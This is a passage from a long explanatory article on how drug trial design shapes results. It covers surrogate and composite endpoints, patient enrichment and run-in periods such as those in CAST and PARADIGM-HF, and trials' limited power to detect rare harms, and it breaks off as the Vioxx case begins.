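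The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). That is about one extra death for every 22 people who took the drugs, and a relative risk of 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early because of the excess deaths. Journal Watch's summary gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. In August 1991, the investigators also stopped the moricizine part early for the same reason, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

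Most of the excess deaths on encainide and flecainide were from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. But deaths from other heart problems were also more common, with 17 in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group. The difference was mainly among patients who had another heart attack, and the investigators couldn't explain it. Non-fatal events such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the extra deaths.

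A trial that measured only extra heartbeats would have been a clear success. With 100 patients in each group, it would probably have recorded about 8 deaths on the drugs and 3 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What makes a surrogate valid

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes two requirements for a valid surrogate. It should be associated with the outcome in individual patients, as extra heartbeats were with death. Across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate should also reliably predict its effect on the outcome.

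Longer survival among patients whose tumours shrink proves little about a drug on its own. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have slow-growing cancers and will live 24 months, and the other 50 have aggressive cancers and will live 12 months, whatever treatment they get. A drug shrinks the tumours of 40 patients with slow-growing cancers and 10 with aggressive ones. The patients whose tumours shrank will live 21.6 months on average and the others 14.4 months, yet the drug hasn't lengthened anyone's life.

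For the second part, researchers collect many trials and plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on survival. They usually summarise the fit as R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the effects on the surrogate account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). According to the prostate cancer review, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole confidence interval for R² is above about 0.72, invalid if the whole interval is below about 0.49, and uncertain otherwise.

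The table gives results from two studies. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviewed 18 articles on colorectal cancer and reported the median R² for each surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in randomized clinical trials testing antibody-drug conjugates* (2025) analysed 25 trials of drugs that use an antibody to carry a poison to tumour cells. Disease-free survival, in the first row, is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

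| Trials | Surrogate | R² with overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier-stage colon cancer | Disease-free survival | 0.92 |
| Metastatic colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | 0.55 |
| Metastatic colorectal cancer | Response rate | 0.33 |
| Antibody-drug conjugates, advanced solid tumours | Progression-free survival | 0.79 |
| Antibody-drug conjugates, advanced solid tumours | Response rate | 0.47 |

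The antibody-drug study calls progression-free survival a robust surrogate, but the confidence interval for its R² runs from 0.66 to 0.92, so its validity is uncertain by the German standard. The interval for response rate runs from 0.11 to 0.83, which is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.

Response rate is usually a worse surrogate for survival than progression-free survival is. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies of 20 types of cancer. The link between tumour response and survival varied widely, with no clear pattern by cancer type, and appeared weaker than the link between response and progression. *The Relationship Between Response Rate and Survival Benefits in Randomized Immunotherapy Studies* (Stebbing, 2025) found much the same in 55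 trials of drugs that help the immune system attack tumours.

A surrogate that works for one kind of drug can also fail for another. In the Swiss data, immune checkpoint inhibitors cut the rate of progression by 28 percent and the death rate by 29 percent. Targeted drugs, which block particular molecules, cut progression by 52 percent but deaths by only 26 percent. In ovarian cancer the figures were 45 and 13 percent. Later treatments may explain some of these gaps, because they can help patients in the control group catch up in survival after their cancer progresses. Even so, nobody can estimate the survival gain from a 50 percent cut in progression without knowing the cancer and the type of drug.

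### What 385 cancer approvals rested on

A study published in JAMA in July 2026 shows how much the FDA has come to rely on these measures. Brian Shkabari and colleagues, at a cancer research institute in Kingston, Ontario, examined 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers from 2006 to 2025. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports the main results:

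| Primary endpoint | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate | 10% | 42.6% |

So the surrogate that grew most was the one with the weaker link to survival.

The number of approvals based on survival still rose, however. The percentages imply that the FDA approved only about 30 uses of cancer drugs in the first period and about 155 in the last. Approvals based on survival went from about 12 to about 29, while those based on response rate went from about 3 to about 66. Most of the additional approvals were based on weaker measures than survival.

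Part of the decline in survival as an endpoint comes from single-arm trials, whose share rose from 12.9 to 37.2 percent. Tumours seldom shrink much without treatment, so these trials can measure shrinkage, but survival is hard to interpret without a control group. Single-arm trials can't explain the whole decline, because if none of them used survival, the share of randomised trials that used it still fell from about 46 to 30 percent.

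### Approval before and after the evidence on survival

The FDA can approve a cancer drug on a surrogate endpoint in two ways. Under accelerated approval, which is for serious diseases with an unmet need, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. Regular approval doesn't require that trial, as *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* points out. Shkabari and colleagues found that most recent approvals based on surrogates were regular, which they consider a problem because it removes the "safety net of confirmatory trials".

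Regular approval is easier to defend when the surrogate predicts overall survival as reliably as disease-free survival does in colon cancer. But *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counted about 194 uses of surrogates between 1992 and 2019 and found that about one in three was the first use of that surrogate in that type of cancer. In those cases, the evidence linking the surrogate to survival was often weak or absent.

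Companies have to follow up accelerated approvals, so these approvals give a rough idea of how often a promising surrogate leads to a real benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* looked at 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017 with more than five years of follow-up. For 19 (41 percent), the confirmatory trial showed no improvement in survival or quality of life, and for another 7 the results weren't yet available. So at most 20 (43 percent) had a demonstrated benefit.

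Companies can also confirm a result on one surrogate with a result on another. The same study found that 29 of 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval relied on surrogates. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020. The FDA had accepted the benefit of 51 as verified, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival, so at least 24 of the verified ones lacked such evidence. Some of those drugs may still lengthen life, since the effect on survival was unknown for 33 of the 90.

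Once a company has regular approval, it has little to gain from a survival trial that could reduce its sales, unless doctors, insurers or the regulator insist on one.

### The FDA's draft guidance on survival

In *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (August 2025), the FDA proposed that companies use survival as the primary endpoint when feasible, particularly in cancers that kill quickly. The agency accepted that this may be impractical in slow-growing cancers or where existing treatments already keep patients alive for many years.

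The bigger change is that the agency wants every randomised cancer trial to be able to assess whether the drug shortens lives, even when survival is not the primary endpoint. In several past programmes, drugs acted against the tumour but worsened survival because their toxicity outweighed that benefit. In the draft, the agency asks companies to specify in advance how large an increase in deaths their trial should be able to rule out, and to collect enough data to do so.

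This could require much larger or longer trials. Suppose a trial ends after 120 progressions, by which time 30 patients in each group have died. The hazard ratio for death is 1.0, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.7, so the drug might cut the death rate by 40 percent or raise it by two-thirds. If the drug has no effect on survival, the trial would need about 610 deaths to have a 90 percent chance of ruling out a 30 percent increase in the death rate. The draft allows looser standards when a trial can't feasibly reach that many deaths, such as using a lower confidence level, which narrows the interval, or judging by the best estimate alone.

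The FDA's draft also discourages two design choices that make survival harder to interpret. One is crossover, in which patients in the control group can switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses. Crossover helps recruitment, and it may be the only decent option when no other treatment exists, but it can hide both benefit and harm. *Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals* judged that 17 of 123 randomised trials had used it inappropriately. The other is assigning more patients to the new drug than to the control group, which makes the comparison less precise.

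In draft guidance, the FDA says that accelerated approval may be the best route when survival results are very uncertain but a surrogate looks good, with regular approval to follow once the survival data are adequate. This is close to what Shkabari and colleagues want, but even a final version of the guidance wouldn't bind companies. *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that researchers, manufacturers and advocacy groups welcomed parts of the draft, while some commenters wanted more freedom in choosing endpoints.

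### How a composite can mislead

Progression-free survival is both a surrogate and a composite, since it counts either tumour growth or death. Composites are also common in heart disease trials, which might count deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures to open a blocked artery.

Suppose two heart drugs, A and B, are each compared with a placebo in trials with 2,000 patients per group, and no patient has more than one event.

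| Event | Placebo | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Heart attack | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Repeat procedure | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Any of the three | 15% | 12% | 12% |

Drug A has a relative risk of 0.80 on the composite, with a p-value of about 0.006. Its maker can truthfully say that the drug reduced the risk of "death, heart attack or repeat procedure" by 20 percent, although only repeat procedures became less common. There were 40 deaths in each group, too few to show much about the drug's effect on the risk of death. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to a 54 percent increase.

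Drug B has the same result on the composite, but deaths rise by half. The composite counts a death and a repeat procedure equally, so avoiding four procedures in every 100 patients outweighs the extra death. Repeat procedures also depend on a doctor's decision, so their number is easily biased in a trial without blinding.

A composite can still be useful because it lets a company run a smaller trial than one that counts only deaths, which may need many thousands of patients. It also replaces separate tests of death, heart attacks and procedures with a single test, so the company has one chance of a lucky result instead of three. Including deaths prevents a lethal drug from appearing to reduce heart attacks because some patients died before they could have one. A composite works best when its components matter about equally to patients and the drug affects them all to a similar extent.

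The components of a composite endpoint often differ in how much they matter to patients and in how much the treatment affects them. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González and colleagues, 2007) examined 114 trials and found large differences of both kinds in 45 of the 84 composites with enough data. On average, the drugs and other treatments reduced deaths by 8 percent, compared with 33 percent for the components that mattered least to patients.

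A trial's abstract may not show which components of a composite endpoint the treatment improved. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (Cordoba et al., 2010) reviewed 40 trials published in 2008. In 28 of them, the components were not of similar importance, and 20 of those combined death with admission to hospital. Sixteen trials had a significant result on the composite, and in 11 of these the abstract wrongly implied that the treatment had also improved the most important component. Readers can check this by looking at the results for each component, but only 24 of the 40 trials gave reliable figures for the composite and all its parts. In 13 of the 40, the definition of the composite changed between the abstract, methods and results.

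### Who chooses the endpoint?

The company proposes the endpoint, but the regulator often shares responsibility for it. The FDA has published a table of acceptable surrogates since 2018, as a US law required, and updates it every six months. The agency uses surrogates in more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group, according to *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022). The FDA long accepted lower blood sugar, for example, as evidence that a diabetes drug worked. A company that picks a measure from the table is following the agency's advice, even if the measure also suits its drug.

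The FDA sometimes accepts an endpoint that its own advisers doubt. In September 2026 it granted accelerated approval to camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, for patients who test positive for a particular mutation during their existing treatment (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to camizestrant combination for HR+ metastatic breast cancer*, 2026). In May, The Cancer Letter had reported that the agency's advisers voted against the drug, and it described the vote as a decision against using a biomarker to judge progression, at least for now.

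It is harder to tell whether companies choose surrogates more often than independent researchers would in the same circumstances. Ridker and Torres (2006), in *Reported Outcomes in Major Cardiovascular Clinical Trials*, examined 324 trials from three leading journals. Trials with surrogate endpoints favoured the newer treatment 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for trials with clinical endpoints, regardless of who funded them. Surrogates therefore seem to improve any sponsor's chances of a favourable result, but this doesn't show that companies use them more than others do.

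Some evidence suggests that practical considerations matter a good deal in the choice of endpoint. According to *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, survival remained the most common endpoint in trials behind FDA approvals for these cancers between 2006 and January 2025, though nearly half the trials relied on surrogates. Many gastrointestinal cancers kill quickly, so a company doesn't have to wait long to count deaths.

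Companies have also become more willing to test survival formally as a secondary endpoint. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that none of the Swiss approval trials from 2001 to 2005 tested it with proper control of false positives, compared with 57 percent of those from 2016 to 2020. This is some evidence against the prediction that companies avoid measures on which their drugs might fail. But the risk is limited, because a drug that misses a secondary endpoint can still win approval on the primary one.

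## Who is allowed into the trial, and who is screened out first?

The same drug, measured on the same endpoint, can look better in some patients than in others. A company therefore has good reason to choose its patients carefully, and the FDA encourages it to. The agency calls this enrichment, which means using a patient characteristic to select a group in which a trial is more likely to detect the drug's effect, if there is one. The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) describes three kinds: reducing random variation in the results, recruiting patients likely to have the event being counted, and recruiting patients likely to respond to the drug.

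### Less noise, more events, larger effects

Patients' results vary for reasons unrelated to the drug, such as forgotten tablets. In the 1960s, researchers planning blood pressure trials for the US Veterans Administration gave candidates placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce. They admitted only people whose urine fluoresced at two visits in a row, which showed that they had been taking the tablets.

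Recruiting high-risk patients usually increases a drug's absolute effect without changing its relative effect. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that a drug halves the death rate, a trial needs about 1,200 patients if the rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, but about 12,500 if it falls from 1 to 0.5 percent. CONSENSUS, an early trial of the heart failure drug enalapril, recruited only people with the most severe form of the disease. In the placebo group, 44 percent died within six months, so 253 patients were enough to show that enalapril saved lives. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000. The FDA also recommends enrolling high-risk patients in trials that check whether diabetes drugs harm the heart.

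Recruiting likely responders increases the relative effect as well. Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, blocks a protein called HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers make in excess. In women with advanced cancers of this type, it added about five months to median survival. The FDA estimates that the gain would have been less than two months in a trial open to everyone with advanced breast cancer. When a drug works in one patient in four and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is a quarter as large, and a trial of all patients has to be 16 times as large as a trial of responders alone. Trastuzumab can also damage the heart, so three-quarters of the women in such a trial would have run that risk without benefiting.

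### How run-ins and withdrawal trials work

A company can't always pick the right patients from their medical records, so it may first use a placebo run-in, in which every candidate takes a placebo for a few weeks, usually without knowing it. The staff then drop those who improve anyway or who don't take their tablets, and randomise the rest. This is common in trials for depression and high blood pressure, because people often enrol when their symptoms or readings are at their worst and would have improved without treatment. The Physicians' Health Study, a trial in doctors, used an 18-week run-in to find people who would keep taking their tablets. It excluded about a third, and those who remained took 90 percent of their tablets over the next five years.

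In an active run-in, every candidate first takes the drug being tested. Those who can't tolerate it leave, and in some trials so do those who don't respond. The researchers then randomise the rest to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo or a rival drug. CAST, the trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, began with an active run-in.

A randomised withdrawal trial starts with patients who are already doing well on the drug, sometimes after months or years of treatment. Half, chosen at random, switch to a placebo while the rest stay on the drug, and staff record whose symptoms come back. One such trial, with only 28 patients, helped to win approval for nifedipine as a treatment for angina caused by spasms of the heart's arteries. Of the 15 patients who switched to a placebo, five had to leave early, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on nifedipine. Researchers can use this design where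 a long placebo-controlled trial would be unethical, because patients spend little time on the placebo and can leave as soon as their symptoms return.

The result of a randomised withdrawal trial applies only to people who have already responded to the drug. Suppose 1,000 people start a drug, 400 improve, and the trial randomises those 400 to stay on it or switch to a placebo. If 50 percent of the placebo group relapse, compared with 20 percent of those who stay on the drug, there will be 30 fewer relapses per 100 patients randomised. But only 40 of every 100 people who start the drug improve, so continued treatment prevents about 12 relapses per 100 people who start. Some drugs also cause symptoms when people stop them suddenly, and researchers running a withdrawal trial can mistake these for the return of the disease.

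### How an active run-in hides side effects

Suppose 1,000 people enter an active run-in and 150 of them, or 15 percent, can't tolerate the drug. Of those, 120 find out quickly and drop out before randomisation. The other 30 find out later, among the 880 people who remain, so the trial reports an intolerance rate of 3.4 percent. That is less than a quarter of the rate a doctor should expect among new patients, even though the company hasn't concealed anything.

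The run-in can reverse a comparison. Suppose 10 percent of patients can't tolerate a rival drug, and the trial has no run-in for the rival. If trouble with one drug doesn't predict trouble with the other, the reported intolerance rate will be 3.4 percent for the company's drug and 10 percent for the rival, although the rival is easier to tolerate.

The run-in has a much smaller effect on the drug's apparent benefit. If the drug prevents 20 percent of heart attacks in people who take it and none in people who stop, it reduces heart attacks by 17 percent across all 1,000 people and by about 19 percent among the 880 who remain after the run-in.

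The FDA says something similar happened in two large trials of carvedilol, another heart failure drug. The drug clearly helped the patients who entered the randomised phase, but the run-in had removed people who couldn't tolerate it, some of whom died. Carvedilol therefore seemed better tolerated than it would be in patients just starting treatment. Deaths in a run-in are hard to interpret because there is no control group. The moricizine part of CAST avoided this problem by randomising patients to the drug or a placebo during the run-in as well, and many more died on the drug than on the placebo.

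### PARADIGM-HF

PARADIGM-HF led to the approval of sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that Novartis sells as Entresto. The tablet combines a new drug, sacubitril, with an older one, valsartan, and Novartis compared it with enalapril, by then a standard treatment. Patients first stopped their usual drug of this type and took enalapril for about two weeks. Those who tolerated it then took sacubitril-valsartan for about four weeks, and only those who tolerated both were randomised.

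Unger's *Office Director Decisional Memo* (2015) explains why the FDA approved sacubitril-valsartan. Of the 10,521 people who entered the run-in, 1,102 left while taking enalapril and 982 while taking sacubitril-valsartan. Novartis randomised 8,442, including six who had failed the run-in and were included by mistake. Among patients on sacubitril-valsartan, 21.8 percent died of cardiovascular causes or were hospitalised for heart failure, compared with 26.5 percent of those on enalapril (hazard ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87).

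After randomisation, 10.4 percent of the patients on sacubitril-valsartan stopped taking it because of an adverse event, a medical problem that the drug may or may not have caused. But 5.9 percent of those who tried it in the run-in had already left for the same reason. Together these figures imply that about 15 percent of people who start the drug would stop because of an adverse event, roughly one and a half times the rate in the randomised phase. That estimate leaves out everyone who couldn't tolerate enalapril and so never tried the new drug. The US label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, warns that because of the run-in, the side-effect rates it lists are "lower than expected in practice".

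Vinay Prasad, who later joined the FDA, criticized the design in *Let’s Take a Close Look at PARADIGM-HF* (2014), a post on a New England Journal of Medicine blog. He argued that run-ins exaggerate a drug's benefits and leave a group of patients that nobody can clearly describe. He also thought the trial had answered the wrong question. Doctors want to know which drug to start, but PARADIGM-HF tested whether people who had tolerated both drugs should stay on the new one or go back to enalapril. Any harm from suddenly stopping the new drug would have counted against enalapril.

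Two of the trial's leaders, Milton Packer and John McMurray, replied in NEJM's *Perspectives on PARADIGM-HF* (2014) that a run-in mimics ordinary practice, because doctors don't keep patients on a drug they can't tolerate. According to Packer, the FDA had strongly supported the double run-in, and an earlier trial that showed enalapril saved lives had used one too. Prasad answered that a trial closer to practice would randomise patients at the start, let them switch if they had trouble, and count everyone's results.

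They also disagreed about the dose. Novartis had aimed for 20 mg of enalapril a day, although the label allowed 40 mg. The new tablet, however, delivered the maximum dose of valsartan. Prasad thought the extra valsartan might explain the whole result, and would have preferred to give everyone valsartan and add either sacubitril or a placebo. Packer pointed out that doctors in CONSENSUS had aimed for 40 mg of enalapril but their patients had averaged only 18.4 mg, slightly less than the 18.9 mg in PARADIGM-HF. He also said that fewer than 10 percent of heart failure patients would have been suitable for the trial Prasad wanted, because most weren't taking a drug like valsartan.

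The run-in probably doesn't account for the drug's advantage over enalapril. Both randomised groups had been through it, and losing a fifth of the candidates could not easily make a useless drug appear to prevent a fifth of these events. In *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization*, Desai, Solomon and colleagues (2016) tested this by estimating what the result would have been if the people who dropped out had stayed. The new drug still did better, according to a summary by ReachMD. But the dropouts were never randomised, so the estimate relies on randomised patients who resembled them.

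Packer's argument is sound for a patient who has already taken the drug for a few weeks without trouble. The label recommends starting most adults on half the target dose and doubling it after two to four weeks, much as the run-in did, so doctors soon find out whether a patient can take it. But the trial's figures are too optimistic for a patient who hasn't started, especially one who is very ill. *Tolerability of Sacubitril/Valsartan in Advanced Heart Failure* (American College of Cardiology, 2022) describes a trial in which about one in six people with advanced disease couldn't tolerate even the lowest starting dose during a short run-in.

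### Patients who never reach the run-in

Most selection happens earlier, through the protocol's exclusion criteria. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Controlled Trials Published in High-Impact General Medical Journals* (Van Spall, Toren and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 283 trials published between 1994 and 2006. Of these, 81 percent excluded people with common medical conditions, 54 percent excluded people taking commonly prescribed medicines, and about 39 percent excluded older adults because of their age. The reviewers considered only 47 percent of the exclusion criteria strongly justified, and 12 percent of the trials didn't report their criteria.

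Industry-sponsored trials were more likely than others to exclude people because of age, other illnesses or other medicines. This is what we would expect if companies avoided patients likely to suffer side effects. But drug trials and trials at several hospitals also had longer lists of exclusions, and companies run many of both, so the type of trial may explain some of the difference, rather than the sponsor's motives.

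*What Type of Patients Did PARAGON-HF Select?* (2020) shows how much a trial's patients can differ from those doctors treat. PARAGON-HF was a later trial of sacubitril-valsartan, in people with heart failure whose hearts still pump out a normal share of their blood with each beat. The researchers applied its entry rules to 427 ordinary patients with this condition and followed them for a median of about four years.

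| Patients | Share of the 427 | Died of cardiac causes or went into hospital with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Would have qualified for the trial | 40% | 38% |
| Did not meet the entry requirements | 41% | 17% |
| Met the requirements but had a reason for exclusion | 19% | 49% |

The rules would have excluded most low-risk patients, as enrichment is meant to do, but they would also have excluded the patients at highest risk, for whom doctors may most need to know whether the drug works.

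The choice of countries also affects which kinds of patients enter a trial. Only about 5 percent of the patients in PARADIGM-HF came from the United States. Unger noted that 15 percent of all the patients had an implanted defibrillator or a similar device, compared with 60 percent of the American patients. He was reassured that the drug also beat enalapril among the about 434 Americans.

Trial patients also get more help. In Sensible Medicine's *Heart Failure in Trials vs Heart Failure in the Average Hospital/Clinic*, the cardiologist John Mandrola points out that trials have nurses who make sure patients understand and take their medicines, but his patients in rural Kentucky don't have that support.

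### When enrichment misleads

Enrichment makes trials smaller and faster, exposes fewer people to drugs that can't help them, and can reveal a good drug's effect that would be lost in an average across all patients. Companies declare it in their protocols, and researchers with no drug to sell use it too, as in CAST and the veterans' blood pressure trials. According to an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance, quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, trials aren't designed to show how well a treatment works in a random sample of the population.

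Selecting patients does no harm when the label matches the trial and doctors can recognise the right patients. A laboratory can test a tumour for HER2 before doctors prescribe trastuzumab, so the women who take the drug resemble the women in the trials. Doctors have no such test when a company has selected patients by giving them the drug and keeping those who responded. The FDA accepts that the benefit for an unselected patient could then be substantially smaller than the trial's average, and wants the label to make this clear. The problem is less serious for a painkiller, because patients can tell whether it works and stop if it doesn't, but someone may take a drug to prevent heart attacks for decades without knowing whether it works for them.

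A result from selected patients can be badly wrong for other patients. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug related to enalapril, makes some people cough. In a trial that the FDA cites, researchers recruited 84 people who had coughed on a drug of this type and confirmed that lisinopril made them cough. They then randomised them to lisinopril, losartan or a third drug that doesn't cause coughing. On lisinopril, 97 percent coughed, compared with 18 percent on losartan. This result, which appears on losartan's label, is useful to a patient who already coughs on lisinopril. A patient who has never taken either drug has a far lower risk of coughing on lisinopril than 97 percent. The FDA uses rates of 5 percent for lisinopril's class of drugs and 1 percent for losartan's to show why a trial in unselected patients would need about 800 people to detect the difference.

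## Why do trials miss rare harms?

Even a trial that admits every kind of patient can miss a serious harm if too few people take the drug. The number needed to detect the harm depends on how common it is among people who take the drug and among people who don't.

### What it means to see no cases

Suppose 1,500 people take a new drug and none has liver failure. If the drug caused liver failure in 1 user in 500, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5 percent. The upper 95 percent limit on the risk is therefore about 1 in 500. When a large number of patients, n, take a drug and none has the harm, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a million people then took the drug, as many as 2,000 could have liver failure without contradicting the trial.

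A trial can easily record no cases of a rarer harm. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 1,500 patients is affected. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 86 percent.

Liver failure is so unusual that two or three cases would worry the investigators. Heart attacks are different, because some patients will have them anyway, and the question is whether the drug causes more. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a heart attack within a year without the drug and 1.5 percent with it. For 80 percent power, each group needs

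n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700 patients

The 1.96 comes from the p-value cut-off of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two groups. The formula divides by the square of the difference the trial is meant to detect, so detecting a difference half as large takes nearly four times as many patients. With 1,500 patients in each group, the power is only about 23 percent.

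A small increase in a common illness can hurt far more people than a rare, dramatic side effect. If a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 to 1.5 percent, a million users will have 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, while a 1 in 10,000 risk of liver failure would mean 100 cases. Doctors may well report the liver failures to the regulator, but they are unlikely to suspect the drug in the heart attacks, because 10,000 users would have had one that year anyway. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) also argue, in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, that doctors' reports can reveal rare reactions but not a rise in common illnesses that take a long time to develop.

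### How little a weak trial proves

Companies often describe a trial that found no significant increase in a harm as reassuring, but how reassuring it should be depends on the trial's power. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drugs cause a certain harm, and that each drug is tested in a trial with 20 percent power and a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding the harm in a safe drug. The trials will miss 80 of the 100 harmful drugs and correctly clear 855 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 935 drugs with a null result, 80 are harmful, so a null result lowers the probability that a drug causes the harm only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent.

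| Power to detect the harm | Chance the drug is harmful after a null result | Chance it is harmful after an alarming result | Chance of an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% | 13.5% |

Economic theory predicts that a company already selling the drug will prefer the weakest of these trials. That trial is half as likely as the strongest to produce an alarming result, and such a result is easier to dismiss because it is probably a false alarm.

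### What regulators ask for before approval

The main international standard is guideline E1 of the International Council for Harmonisation, which the European Medicines Agency published as *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995). It covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening, such as arthritis or high blood pressure. It calls for about 1,500 people in total to have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and 100 for at least a year.

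By the rule of three, if none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true risk over a year could still be as high as 3 percent. The guideline gives the same figure and calls it reasonable assurance, but does not explain why 3 percent is low enough. It also says that companies are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The long-term data often come from studies with no control group, which makes a rise in heart attacks especially hard to detect.

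Under E1, regulators may want a larger or longer programme if animal studies, similar drugs or the drug's own pharmacology suggest a harm that develops late, or if the benefit is small or rests on a surrogate endpoint. If a drug might add to an illness that is already common among its users, the trials may need enough power to detect an increase of a stated size. E1 therefore provides for a trial that could detect extra heart attacks, but only if someone decides that the drug needs one.

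Duijnhoven and colleagues counted how many people had taken each of 200 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2000 and 2010. The median was 438 for rare-disease drugs and 1,708 for the rest. The median for successful applications in Britain in the late 1980s was 1,480, so trial programmes had barely grown. About 80 percent of the 84 drugs for long-term use met the guideline's minimum numbers, which the researchers took to be 1,000 people in total, 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year.

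In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (2026), Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues repeated this analysis for 498 medicines approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of patients in the safety population was 1,787 for ordinary drugs and 333 for rare-disease drugs. They report that the share of long-term drugs below the recommended numbers rose from 20 to 46 percent, but much of that rise comes from how they treated missing data. For 57 of the 154 long-term drugs, the public documents didn't say how many patients had taken the drug for six months. Bouwman and colleagues counted these drugs as falling short, whereas the earlier study had counted such drugs as meeting the standard. Only 29 of the 154 drugs, or 19 percent, demonstrably fell short, about the same as the 20 percent in the earlier study.

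The length of a trial can matter as much as its size. Bouwman and colleagues describe ingenol mebutate, a gel for sun-damaged skin that the European Union approved in 2012. The company had tested it in 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. The gel was withdrawn in 2020 after evidence linked it to skin cancer, a risk that trials of such short treatment had not revealed.

The number of patients a trial needs to detect a modest harm before approval depends on how common that harm is without the drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each group to confirm the rise in heart attacks suspected with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. That figure assumes that about 36 patients in 10,000 have a heart attack without the drug. In people with a 5 percent risk, about 1,900 per group would be enough to detect the same relative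 increase. The FDA later required heart-safety trials of new diabetes drugs.

### After approval

Companies that can't find rare harms before approval could look for them afterwards, once thousands of people are taking the drug. Under German law, one purpose of companies' post-marketing studies is to assess rare side effects, and companies must register every such study. Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues (2017), in *Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety*, examined the records of 558 studies registered between 2008 and 2010. Some of the team belonged to Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, which had to sue two German authorities for the information.

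The median study planned to include 600 patients, fewer than a typical drug is tested on before approval, and only 21 of the 558 studies planned to include more than 10,000. A study needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 user in 10,000. Most of the studies with a written plan would have followed patients on the drug without a suitable comparison group, so they could not have detected a modest rise in heart attacks however many patients they included.

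The companies planned to pay doctors a median of €200 per patient. Some contracts also required the doctors to report side effects only to the company. Spelsberg and colleagues found journal articles from just five of the studies, and couldn't match any side-effect report in the regulator's database to any of the studies. The database doesn't record which study a report came from, so the lack of matches doesn't prove that side effects went unreported. The researchers also had only the planned numbers, and those were missing for one study in six.

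Marketing may explain the size of these studies better than a wish to hide harms does. The median study had only eight patients per doctor, which is inefficient for collecting data but effective for introducing a drug to many doctors. *Impact of physicians’ participation in non-interventional post-marketing studies on their prescription habits* found that German doctors who took part in such studies prescribed more of the company's drug than similar doctors who didn't.

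### Vioxx

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so people who take these drugs for years can develop bleeding ulcers. Merck's rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx from 1999, blocks only COX-2. The company hoped it would relieve pain as well as the older drugs and cause fewer ulcers.

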